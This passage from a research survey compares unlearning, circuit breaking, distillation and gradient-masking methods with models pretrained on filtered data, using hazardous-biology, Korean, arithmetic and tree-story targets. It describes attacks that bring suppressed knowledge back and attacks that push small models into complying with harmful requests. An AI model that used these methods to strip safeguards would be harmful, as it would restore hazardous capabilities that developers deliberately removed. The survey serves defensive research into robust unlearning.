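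Their mathematical argument starts from mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used to define removal. Suppose that X is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that the correct answer Y is equal to X. The model's output is aX, where a is its only adjustable number, and a is 0 when the developer releases the model. The output is then always 0 and has no mutual information with the answer. For an attacker who fine-tunes on correct answers, the loss is

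L(a) = ½(a − 1)²,

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. A single gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1 and the loss to zero. A developer could have produced this model by complete filtering, training its other parts on safe data and never touching a. The model knows nothing about the answer, but its input already contains the feature it needs, so it learns the answer at once.

Any guarantee that a model with zero information relearns slowly would have to cover this model too, so it could not rule out relearning in a single step. A real filtered model is much further from producing the answers, but it was trained on plenty of ordinary biology, which may help it learn the rest faster.

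Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, but fine-tuning acts on the weights, so two models that give identical answers can learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues used this to make the strong-filter model learn faster and the unfiltered twin learn more slowly, without adding data or changing the answers either model gave before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and tested them on the other 100. Each figure in the table comes from three runs.

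| Model | Form of the weights | Final score on training questions | Final score on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered twin | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Strong filter | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

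With the weights as released, the filtered model ended 14.7 points behind the twin on the held-out questions. Rewriting the filtered model's weights cut that gap to 6 points and closed the gap on the training questions. Rewriting the twin's weights instead left the twin slightly behind the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier study's tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular form of the weights.

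That claim is broader than the experiment supports, and elsewhere they limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget". They didn't try to make the twin learn faster, although an attacker could rewrite either model. A fair comparison would use the fastest-learning form of each model, and the twin might then be ahead again. Six points of the held-out gap also remained.

The questions are another difficulty. Rosati and colleagues used all 1,273 of them, including those that a model can answer from the choices alone. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, almost the same as the released filtered model scored after fine-tuning. Some of the models' gains from training on 1,173 of the questions may have come from learning the question-writers' habits. With 100 held-out questions, one score has a sampling error of about 5 points, and all three runs used the same 100. The original test trained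 the models on papers for more than thirty times as long and scored them on the repaired question sets. Nobody has repeated that test with rewritten weights.

Even so, the experiment casts doubt on any recovery budget measured with a single training recipe. After a few hundred updates, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0%, close to the untouched twin's 52.8% on the full benchmark, so by this measure it had recovered. The released version was well short of that after the same training.

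Rosati and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes close to comparing an unlearned model with a filtered one. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four categories, then used an unlearning method to make it forget two of them. Its accuracy on those two fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The unlearned model needed 252 updates on average to relearn them, and a copy that had never had the news training needed 75, a recovery ratio of about 3.4 for the unlearned model.

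On its own, that ratio would suggest that the scrubbed model is harder to teach than an ignorant one. Rewriting the weights of one scrubbed model, again without changing its answers, cut its relearning time from 280 updates to 25. The ratio fell to about 0.33, which would normally suggest that the model still held the knowledge. The comparison is uneven, because only the scrubbed model had its weights rewritten, and in only one run. The control also scored much lower on the two categories that the scrubbed model had kept, 34% against 96%. Still, the same model's ratio was above 1 before the rewrite and below 1 after it.

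In the same preprint, a 160-million-parameter model also received a fixed amount of training on a harmless task at different points in a longer stream of other text. The later the task came, the faster the model tended to relearn it afterwards. The effect was large for sorting news but slight for generating text. The Deep Ignorance twin's scientific papers came in the last 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens, so a suppressed copy of that twin might recover faster than if the papers had come earlier.

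### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

The second fine-tuning test, which doesn't depend on comparing speeds, used the same settings but replaced the biology papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, and the suppressed models began answering the proxy questions again.

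Training a model on encyclopedia articles about other subjects separates ignorance from suppression better than training it on the target text does, because those articles can't teach it the answers to virology questions. If its virology score rises after this training, the answers were already in the weights.

The filtered models still serve as a control here. Any fine-tuning might improve a model's English or its handling of the question format, which could raise its score without teaching it any biology. The filtered models had the same fine-tuning and showed no such gain, so general improvement of that kind can't explain the recovery in the circuit-broken models. Rewriting a filtered model's weights wouldn't change this, because a model can't learn facts from text that doesn't contain them, however fast it learns.

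Fine-tuning on WikiText can show that a model's knowledge was only suppressed, but it can't show that the knowledge is absent. If a suppressed model's score on hazardous knowledge stays flat after this training, the model may lack the knowledge, or the suppression may be strong enough that unrelated training doesn't undo it. Deeb and Roger's attack is a stronger test because it fine-tunes the model on facts of the same kind as the withheld ones. A method that passes the WikiText test should therefore be put through a harder one.

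Circuit breaking fails this way because it adds a small trained adjustment at several layers of the network and leaves the original weights underneath. The team quotes Jain and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually learns a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and that further fine-tuning easily revives the abilities underneath. That explanation fits the result, but the team didn't examine the internal changes that brought the knowledge back.

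Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and could remove the safeguard by accident. An attacker wouldn't need any hazardous text to remove it.

### Disturbing the activations

The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except an attack on the model's internal activations, scored with multiple-choice questions. For this attack, the team searched for a disturbance to the activations at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. The twin with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training resisted the attack better than the filtered models on the multiple-choice set, but the filtered models resisted it better on the cloze set.

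A disturbance fitted to 32 questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others, so it must have brought out something the filtered models already had. The cloze result suggests that this wasn't knowledge of the subject. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the attack taught the models general tricks for choosing among answers, which fits the evidence that much of their 10-point lead over chance on the robust set is test-taking skill. Latent adversarial training did well, as expected, since it trains a model against disturbances of this kind.

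Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack and to prompts with solved examples. It may also have slightly improved their resistance to fine-tuning. The combination is a better safeguard than either method alone, but the filtered model without circuit breaking is a better reference, because a reference is meant to show how a model behaves when it lacks the knowledge, and circuit breaking would add suppression.

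### Answers supplied in the prompt

With a biology abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer most of the team's questions about it that the twin could. Models with circuit breaking, including filtered models to which the team had added it, resisted answering correctly even with the abstract.

The methods differ because circuit breaking disrupts the activations that biothreat information produces, whether the model recalls it or reads it in the prompt. Filtering does not stop the model from understanding a passage in the prompt, because the model reads it with the general language ability it learned from the rest of the corpus.

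No model withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied passage, not even those with both safeguards. The team still doubts that a search tool would help an attacker much in practice, because the attacker could read the search results without the model. It also suggests that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness. The company could serve everyone the same filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use material.

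In comparisons with unlearning, the filtered model is therefore a reference for stored knowledge only. If an unlearned model fails questions whose answers are in the prompt, and the filtered model passes them, the unlearning method has done something other than remove knowledge. An evaluation that used only closed-book questions would count both models as equally ignorant. The comparison can't show whether a method should also stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies.

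### Unlearning without a limit on damage

EleutherAI offers the models for research on unlearning, among other subjects, and has begun such research itself. Its code repository for unlearning experiments uses a filtered model from the suite as its "gold standard". The repository describes a test of several unlearning methods, most of which combine a forget term to remove the target knowledge and a retain term to preserve everything else in their training objective.

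The researchers tune an unlearning method until it performs well. They then run it again without the retain term, fine-tune the resulting model on the target text, and compare its progress with that of the filtered model. According to the repository, the unlearned models are not tamper-resistant even without the retain term.

Dropping the retain term tests whether the need to preserve general ability explains why unlearning methods leave knowledge behind. The retain term could limit removal because the weights that store hazardous virology probably also store ordinary virology. Without that term, the training objective no longer penalizes damage to the model's general ability. If the target knowledge still returns quickly, the need to preserve that ability can't be the reason. The weakness would then lie in the forget term, which may change what the model does with its knowledge without erasing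 it.

The work appears to be unpublished apart from the repository, which is still under development, so the finding is preliminary. The objection about training speed also applies here, because switching off the retain term can change the weights drastically, and a badly damaged model may respond to fine-tuning quite differently from an undamaged one.

### Facts and propensities

Filtering has worked less well when the unwanted text was toxic or generally harmful. Deep Ignorance contrasts its biology results with two 2025 studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Kenneth Li and colleagues (not the group that wrote WMDP), that trained language models on data filtered to remove such text. Both groups found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than unfiltered models given the same safety fine-tuning. They suggested that a model may need to understand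 harmful behaviour to avoid it, or, as Li's group put it, that "bad data may lead to good models".

The team tested two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They used attacks to try to make the models comply with harmful requests, and scored the models on 250 held-out requests. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade both the attempt to comply and the competence of the answer.

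Fine-tuning for 1,218 steps on 3,900 pairs of requests and harmful answers worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones. Prompts containing examples of compliance worked considerably better on the filtered models. Circuit breaking was effective in these tests, while training the models on compliant but incompetent answers was not.

The team hypothesizes that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts that a model can learn only from the small share of documents that contain them. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests, and doesn't require precise information. If so, the earlier groups' explanation may be correct for propensities but wrong for scientific facts. The team points to experiments by Lee and colleagues on models of up to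 500 million parameters, in which removing a capability by training on curated data also held up well under further training.

The hypothesis would explain why examples in a prompt had such different effects. A few compliant answers are enough to show a model how to reply, and it can reply that way to any new request, but a few solved biology questions give it only the format and the facts they contain.

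If the hypothesis is right, it limits the subjects for which a filtered model is a useful reference. The recovery ratio is based on the assumption that someone can remove the text that teaches the target, leaving a model that has to learn it from scratch. Politeness, aggression and willingness to help appear throughout the corpus, so a model filtered for toxic text may pick up toxicity after only a few examples. An unlearned model might then have a ratio near 1 even if unlearning had achieved very little, because the filtered model in the denominator was already close to the target behaviour.

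The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. The biology models are four times as large as the models from Maini and colleagues and have no instruction tuning. Their training data was also filtered differently, and the team scored one set of models on exam questions and the other on graded conversations. Any of these differences could contribute to the contrast, and the team warns against extending the results for the small models to large ones. The team didn't run a cleaner test, which would filter facts and toxic text separately from the same corpus, train one model on each version, and attack both with the same budget.

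## Small models trained without a language or an arithmetic skill

The filters behind the Deep Ignorance models missed some of the target text and removed a great deal of ordinary biology, so it is hard to say exactly what those models lack. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied skills that are much easier to filter out of a corpus. They pretrained one pair of small models with and without Korean, and another pair with and without multiplication and division. They call training on filtered data the gold standard, and compared their unlearned models with the model in each pair trained without the target skill.

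The models were small enough for the team to train its own references. Pretraining took two to three days on four H200 processors for the language models and on one A100 for the arithmetic models.

### Two withheld skills

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Target skill | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
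| Unfiltered twin's training text | English and Korean in equal parts, about 2 billion tokens | All four operations and English, about 100 million tokens |
| Filtered model's training text | English, about 1 billion tokens | Addition, subtraction and English, about 100 million tokens |
| Measure of the target skill | Loss on held-out Korean text | Accuracy on held-out problems |
| Relearning test | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English |

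The Korean and English text came from public collections of web pages. The team generated a million arithmetic problems from templates, some as equations and some as word problems about marbles or cookies. Addition and subtraction used numbers up to 50, multiplication and division used numbers up to 20, and every division had a whole-number answer. That allows only about 800 different multiplications and divisions, so learning the target skill is close to memorizing a large times table.

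Neither filter needs a classifier, because the developer knows which source each document came from. The separation is not quite perfect, since English web pages must contain some multiplication and the occasional Korean phrase. But they contain far less of either than the amount of virology a biothreat filter has to sort through.

The two arithmetic models had the same amount of training. The team replaced the missing problems in the filtered model's data with more English, so addition and subtraction made up about the same share of the data for both models. In the language pair, the unfiltered twin was trained on about as much English as the filtered model plus a similar amount of Korean, so it had roughly twice as much training.

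All of these models are weak. The language twin had a loss of 3.47 on Korean and 4.94 on English, the latter equivalent to choosing among about 140 equally likely tokens at each step. The arithmetic twin correctly answered 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and 86.75% of multiplication and division problems.

For the relearning test, the team measured the target skill every five steps. They repeated each run at ten learning rates and highlighted the best result that any of them had reached at each checkpoint. The curve of these best results shows what an attacker could achieve in a given number of steps with the best learning rate for that number. The 8 million tokens of Korean are less than 1% of the Korean in the twin's pretraining data.

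### Copying a model that never learned the skill

The filtered model let the team train another model to behave as though it had never seen the target text, then test whether that model had lost the knowledge. They call this experiment oracle matching, and the filtered model is the oracle.

It relies on distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. For a stretch of text x, the student's loss is

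KL(T ‖ S) = Σᵥ T(v | x) · log( T(v | x) / S(v | x) ),

where v runs over the vocabulary, T is the teacher's probability and S the student's.

The experiment has four steps.

1. Pretrain the twin on everything and the filtered model on the corpus without the target.
2. Train a copy of the twin to match the filtered model's outputs, using text that includes the target.
3. Train a network with random starting weights to match the same outputs on the same text.
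4. Run the relearning test on both students and on the filtered model.

Both students read Korean in steps 2 and 3, but only as input. Training pushes them to match the poor guesses of a model that never learned Korean, rather than to predict the actual next word as in ordinary training, so they learn almost no Korean from the text.

By the end of distillation, the KL divergence between each student and the filtered model was close to zero. The three models gave nearly identical predictions on the text the team used, so a test of their answers there could hardly have told them apart.

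In the relearning test, the student that began as the twin quickly regained the target skill in both tasks, while the student that began with random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the filtered model. The team later pointed out that the attack was strong enough to bring even the filtered model to 50% on the arithmetic task, though the former twin was still well ahead. Because the filtered model was still far below the twin's original 86.75% when the test ended, the experiment gives no exact recovery ratio.

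The two students had the same architecture, teacher and distillation text, and ended with almost the same outputs, but they started from different weights. Their relearning curves differed, so a model's outputs do not determine how fast it can relearn. The weights of the former twin must have kept something from pretraining that no longer appeared in its outputs.

The experiment shows why the wide definition of scrubbing by Golatkar and colleagues matters. A model's predictions and its loss after 500 steps of fine-tuning are both functions that an attacker can compute from the weights. The model's predictions barely diverged from those of the filtered model, but the two models' losses after fine-tuning were far apart.

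The team concludes that the former twin still had the skill and had learned to suppress it. This is the most likely explanation, but relearning speed is an imperfect measure of stored knowledge, as Rosati and colleagues later showed by rewriting weights. In the language task, the twin had also trained on twice as many tokens as the filtered model, and longer training might help a network learn any new language faster. Testing a model pretrained on English and Finnish, then trained to match the same filtered model, would show how much of the twin's speed came from its earlier training on Korean. This doubt applies less to the arithmetic result, because both models had trained on about 100 million tokens.

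Oracle matching also has access to the filtered model, an advantage no practical method would have, since a developer who already had that model would release it. Ordinary unlearning methods have to guess how such a model would behave, so they are unlikely to remove knowledge more deeply than oracle matching, which imitates the real one almost perfectly.

### Distilling an unlearned model

The random student's result suggested that a fresh network could be trained on the outputs of an ordinary unlearned model and might not inherit the hidden skill, if it picks up only what those outputs express. Lee and colleagues call this procedure Unlearn-and-Distill. It does not require a filtered model, which serves only as the standard of comparison.

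The team began with three unlearning methods, GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU. GradDiff is the gradient difference method that Deeb and Roger also tested. MaxEnt pushes the model toward maximum uncertainty on the target, meaning equal probability for every token. They tried eight learning rates for each method, and the table shows one setting from each search. For RMU it shows the mildest, since every stronger one did more damage to the skill the model was meant to keep.

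| Model | English loss | Korean loss | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.75% |
| GradDiff | 5.08 | 35.13 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.27 | 75.75% | 22.75% |

A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5. MaxEnt brought the Korean loss almost exactly to that value, with little harm to English. GradDiff raised it much higher, making the model confidently wrong. RMU did worst on both tasks. At its mildest setting, the model could still solve nearly a quarter of the target arithmetic problems. A stronger setting cut that share to 6.75% but also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction to 61.5%.

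The team then distilled each unlearned model into a network that started with random weights, using the same text and number of updates as in the twin's pretraining. They ran the relearning test on the unlearned models, the distilled students and the filtered model.

The undistilled models regained the target skill quickly, including those that had seemed most thoroughly unlearned. The distilled students relearned more slowly for all three methods on both tasks, and some were nearly as slow as the filtered model. The weakest result was RMU on arithmetic, where the distilled student relearned quickly. The team attributes this to poor initial suppression. A teacher that still solves some multiplications passes that ability to the student through its outputs, which makes the rest easier to relearn.

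Distillation moved the unlearned models' recovery-budget ratio toward 1. This did not require removing any Korean from the training text, because the student learned from the teacher's suppressed predictions rather than from the Korean itself.

### Trading computation for robustness

Distilling into a random network took about as many training steps as pretraining the filtered model, which removes much of the point of unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a variant, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), that starts from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model. UNDO suppresses the skill with an ordinary unlearning method, perturbs the weights of the resulting model, and repairs the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged unlearned model into it.

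The perturbation is

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself. At α = 1 and β = 1 it is a fresh network, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. The value of β turned out to matter much less than α. Distillation stops when the student has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the skill to keep, or after one pass through the pretraining text.

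The team measured robustness against the filtered model. Let P be a model's performance on the target after the relearning test. Then

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned).

In an invented example, the undistilled model returns to 80% on multiplication and division, the filtered model reaches 50% and the UNDO model reaches 65%. Robustness is then (65 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 0.5. A value of 0 means UNDO is no more robust than ordinary unlearning, and a value of 1 means the UNDO model relearns the target as slowly as a model that was never trained on it.

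This fraction compares scores at a fixed attacker budget, which *UNO* also fixes, so it is not a recovery ratio. A robustness of 0.5 may correspond to a recovery ratio well above or below 0.5, depending on the shape of the curves, and the robustness can change if the test ends earlier or later.

Robustness rose with α, and so did the compute needed for repair. The reported results are medians over five random seeds at each setting. For Korean, robustness increased roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, a meaningful improvement required an α of at least 0.55. UNDO reached half of the filtered model's robustness with about 30% of the training steps needed to pretrain that model, and at its strongest setting it matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of those steps.

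Those percentages cover only the repair. They exclude the compute already used to pretrain the twin, and because they count training steps, they also leave out running the teacher on the text at each distillation step. The saving in labels is much larger. Filtering requires labeling every document in the corpus, while the unlearning step used labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The team compared UNDO at α = 0.6 with methods designed to resist fine-tuning, including RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Several methods did well before relearning, but after 40 steps of it, and more clearly after 500, the others had lost much of their advantage and UNDO stayed closest to the filtered model.

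The researchers also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. No filtered version of Gemma exists to serve as a reference, so they could only compare unlearning methods with one another. They tested seven kinds of relearning attack and reported the most successful against each method. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5 points on average, and other methods offered about the same balance between resistance and general ability.

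Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little repair. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google had trained it on. In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 had needed about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. With so little text, they had to keep α at 0.25 for Gemma, which lowered its MMLU score from 55% to 49%. The score fell to 37% at α = 0.35 and to 25%, the same as guessing, at α = 0.6. The team expects that a company with the original corpus and more computing power would do better. Nobody has yet shown this at the scale of Gemma or above with a filtered model for comparison.

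### Whether Korean resembles hazardous knowledge

Korean is an unusually convenient target for removal because it has its own script and hardly any sentences in an English corpus help a model predict Korean text. Hazardous biology, by contrast, shares vocabulary, methods and many facts with ordinary medicine.

Lee and colleagues summarized their work on the forum LessWrong in June 2025, and the discussion there included evidence on how much this matters. In one experiment with TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, they unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it into a smaller student. The student was vulnerable to relearning, although they would have expected a model trained on stories without trees to resist it. In a preliminary test, they kept an ordinary teacher and removed only the target text from the distillation data, and the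 student still did well on the target. The same approach worked for Korean.

Addie Foote, who ran the Gemma experiments, attributed the difference to the overlap between the target and the remaining text. A teacher's predictions reflect what it has learned wherever the context allows. In her example, a company has data centres in two places, and the developer wants the student never to learn one of them. The developer deletes every sentence that names the secret location and keeps a harmless sentence about the other. A teacher trained on both locations will give some probability to the secret one when it processes the harmless sentence, and the student will copy that probability.

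On this account, a biothreat target is more like the trees than like Korean, because a teacher's predictions could leak knowledge of a dangerous virus at many points in a paper on an ordinary one. Suppressing that knowledge well in the teacher would reduce the leak, but the RMU arithmetic result shows that suppression can fail even on a times table. The near-match between distilled and filtered models is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well the method would work on biology.

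A second doubt was that a model much more capable than these might work out the missing knowledge by reasoning from what it kept. The team answered that reasoning about a field is harder without experience of it, and that some details, such as a particular site's security arrangements, are difficult to derive. They also expect a period in which models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but can't yet recover the knowledge they lost. They note that long chains of reasoning or heavy use of tools would be easier to detect. Experiments on models of 100 million and 300 million parameters can't test any of this, and the same doubt applies to filtered models.

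### What expensive distillation buys

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who also works on unlearning. He liked the idea of distilling after unlearning but questioned whether it differed from filtering. As he understood it, an RMU model produces noise when the text looks harmful and otherwise behaves normally. Distilling it would then amount to using a classifier hidden inside the model to decide which text to learn from. A developer could instead train a small classifier on the same few labelled examples and skip the tokens it flags in the corpus.

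The team replied that unlearning needs very few labels. They added that a developer can test the unlearned teacher and adjust it before spending compute on distillation, whereas a filter's effect can be measured only after a full pretraining run. They also argued that filtering the distillation text doesn't stop an ordinary teacher from leaking knowledge through harmless passages, as in the data-centre example.

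The commenter disagreed with most of this. He argued that a classifier trained on a small labelled set has the same advantage in labels. He also thought that testing the teacher's behaviour may be less informative than it seems, because current unlearning is shallow. A model that no longer helps with a dangerous question may still give informative predictions on the pretraining text that matters. He expected, with only about 60% confidence, that an RMU teacher would leak in the same passages as the original model. Foote thought that small differences in the teacher's predictions on harmless text could be important, but the team had not run the experiment that would settle this.

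They disagreed more sharply about the computation required. The commenter had hoped that 1% of the computation for pretraining might give near-complete robustness. He called using 30% to get half of the filtered model's robustness "brutally expensive", and thought few developers would choose an option between suppression, which takes little computation, and full retraining. Bruce Lee, the lead author, replied that the choice hadn't existed before, and that the attack in their tests was extremely strong. Foote regarded the percentages as a comparison between levels of noise, not as a forecast of how much computation a large developer would need.

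Foote and the commenter were both surprised that full distillation had taken as much compute as pretraining. The commenter would have expected about a tenth as much. Foote suggested that the team may have needed to tune the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the teacher's probabilities favour its top choices, or that the ratio may have been high because they had pretrained the original models only briefly. If the second reason is right, distillation could take a smaller fraction of pretraining compute for models trained longer, but the Gemma experiment was too short to show this.

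Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them the added cost could be little more than that of the unlearning step. The commenter conceded that UNDO at 10% of the full cost might serve as a trial before an expensive distillation run. Neither point helps a developer who wants to release the large model itself.

In a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee is more pessimistic than the paper. He argues that robust unlearning after training may be impossible with little compute, because a network compresses its training text into weights that support many behaviours at once. Removing one behaviour therefore means rebuilding much of that structure. Fine-tuning a model to change its outputs leaves the structure in place, so a relearning attack only has to reconnect it. Lee thinks robust removal requires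 enough damage to the weights, though that isn't sufficient, and that the amount needed depends on the model, its training and the capability.

Oracle matching supports part of this argument by showing that training a model to imitate the lack of a skill can leave the skill easy to recover, even when the model has a perfect example to copy. But it tests only one way of changing a trained model, on two skills and at a small scale, so Lee's suspicion that no low-compute method will ever work goes beyond the evidence. He suggests that developers decide before pretraining what they may later need to remove from a model, and train it to store that material in a chosen set of weights, as a method called gradient routing tries to do.

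## Gradient masking methods measured against filtered models

Gradient routing, the method Lee mentions, keeps the target text in the corpus but confines most of what the model learns from it to a chosen set of weights. The developer deletes those weights after pretraining. The resulting model, called a masked model here, differs from a filtered model because it was trained on the target text, and from an unlearned model in the usual sense because the developer plans the removal before training starts.

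In ordinary training, the network predicts the next token in a forward pass. In the backward pass, backpropagation works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to lower the loss. Masking methods alter the backward pass, and sometimes the forward pass too, depending on the kind of text in the training example.

### Gradient routing and the stories about trees

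Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, attach an adjustable number α to each connection along which the gradient travels. For a text i, the gradient that reaches a component v of the network is

g(v) = Σᵤ αᵢ(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over the components u that take v's output as input. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks learning along that connection, and a negative α trains the weights behind it to predict the text less well.

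The team's removal procedure, Expand-Route-Ablate (ERA), has three steps.

1. Add new neurons to some of the network's layers. In the main experiment the team added 64 to each of the first five layers.
2. Train the network from scratch on all the text. On target text, weaken or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. The strength varies by token. It is greatest for words such as "tree" that occur almost only in target text, and zero for words such as "the".
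3. Delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The experiment used 400,000 stories from TinyStories and a network with 28 million parameters, with trees as the withheld subject. Stories containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals, counted as target text and made up 20% of the data. The filtered model was the same network trained from scratch on the other stories. For the relearning test, the team fine-tuned each model on 64 target stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on unseen target stories. They trained at least five models per setting.

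When the labels were complete, RMU gave the highest loss on tree stories before relearning, but training on the 64 stories undid most of its effect. The filtered model was the most resistant to relearning. ERA's loss after relearning was higher than RMU's, but the two were about equal once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage ERA had done to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text the team routed.

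In sample stories from larger versions of the experiment, with 1.6 million training stories, the models continued an opening about a big oak tree. The filtered model wrote fluently about a shiny character named Bob who goes to a shop for thread, while the ERA model produced broken sentences about ostriches and ice cream trucks. A model can have a high loss on tree stories because it doesn't know about trees or because its English is damaged, and the filtered model's output shows the effect of missing knowledge alone.

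The team also tried routing in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, using about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages and roughly half of the WMDP biology papers. They routed 20 common biology words to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair and 20 steps of relearning on two papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Cloud and colleagues call this striking, but they report no filtered model of that size, so the gap can't be compared with that of a model that had never read the papers.

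### Selective gradient masking on Wikipedia

Cloud's version blocks the gradient at a layer's activations, which also changes what reaches earlier layers. It still lets target text update some weights that the developer will keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which acts on the weights directly.

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the target. The team reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions in the text) and 64 neurons out of 2,048 or 4,096.
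2. Divide the corpus into text labelled as target, text labelled as safe, and unlabelled text.
3. On target text, predict with the whole network and compute every gradient as usual, then set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero before updating.
4. On safe text, switch the reserved weights off during the prediction, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
5. On unlabelled text, train normally.
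6. After pretraining, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The larger experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the withheld subject. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article one topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The team trained two filtered models, one with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and one with a strict filter that also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both trained for as many steps as the unfiltered model. The team then applied RMU to the unfiltered model to produce the unlearned model.

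The relearning test fine-tuned all the weights on equal parts biology and other text until the biology loss fell to the twin's original level. This is the recovery budget defined earlier, so the ratios here are calculated directly from the step counts that Shilov and colleagues report.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens | Ratio to the weak filter | Ratio to the strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
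| RMU on the twin | 50 | 13 million | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 1 | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1 |

The filtered models needed a great deal of text, since 85 million tokens is more than 60% of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the corpus. RMU's ratio is so low that the verdict is the same whichever filter is used, though testing a single fine-tuning recipe does not answer Rosati and colleagues' objection about the form of the weights. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter is less secure. All the step counts are multiples of 25, and if measurements were taken every 25 steps, the lead is only one interval.

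A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen so that their loss on general subjects matched SGTM's. SGTM then recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, until the two curves met, which the team interprets as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

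They also expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty. A 95% penalty on biology means the twin would have reached the same biology loss with 5% of its training compute.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the freed training steps for other articles and became better at general subjects than the twin. The strict filter gained one extra point on biology but removed most of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. This reference model therefore has less background knowledge, which may account for some of its longer recovery.

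Before its reserved weights were deleted, the SGTM model already had a penalty of 85% on biology. The masking had therefore kept the model from learning most of the subject, and deletion removed the little that was left. A looser setting cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was 88%, compared with 95% for the filtered models.

### Successors that replace several filtered models

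Two projects from 2026 extend gradient masking to many subjects at once, and both compare their models with filtered ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents GRAM, a method that adds one small module per sensitive subject to each layer. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the general weights less often or not at all. The developer can then switch each subject's module on or off.

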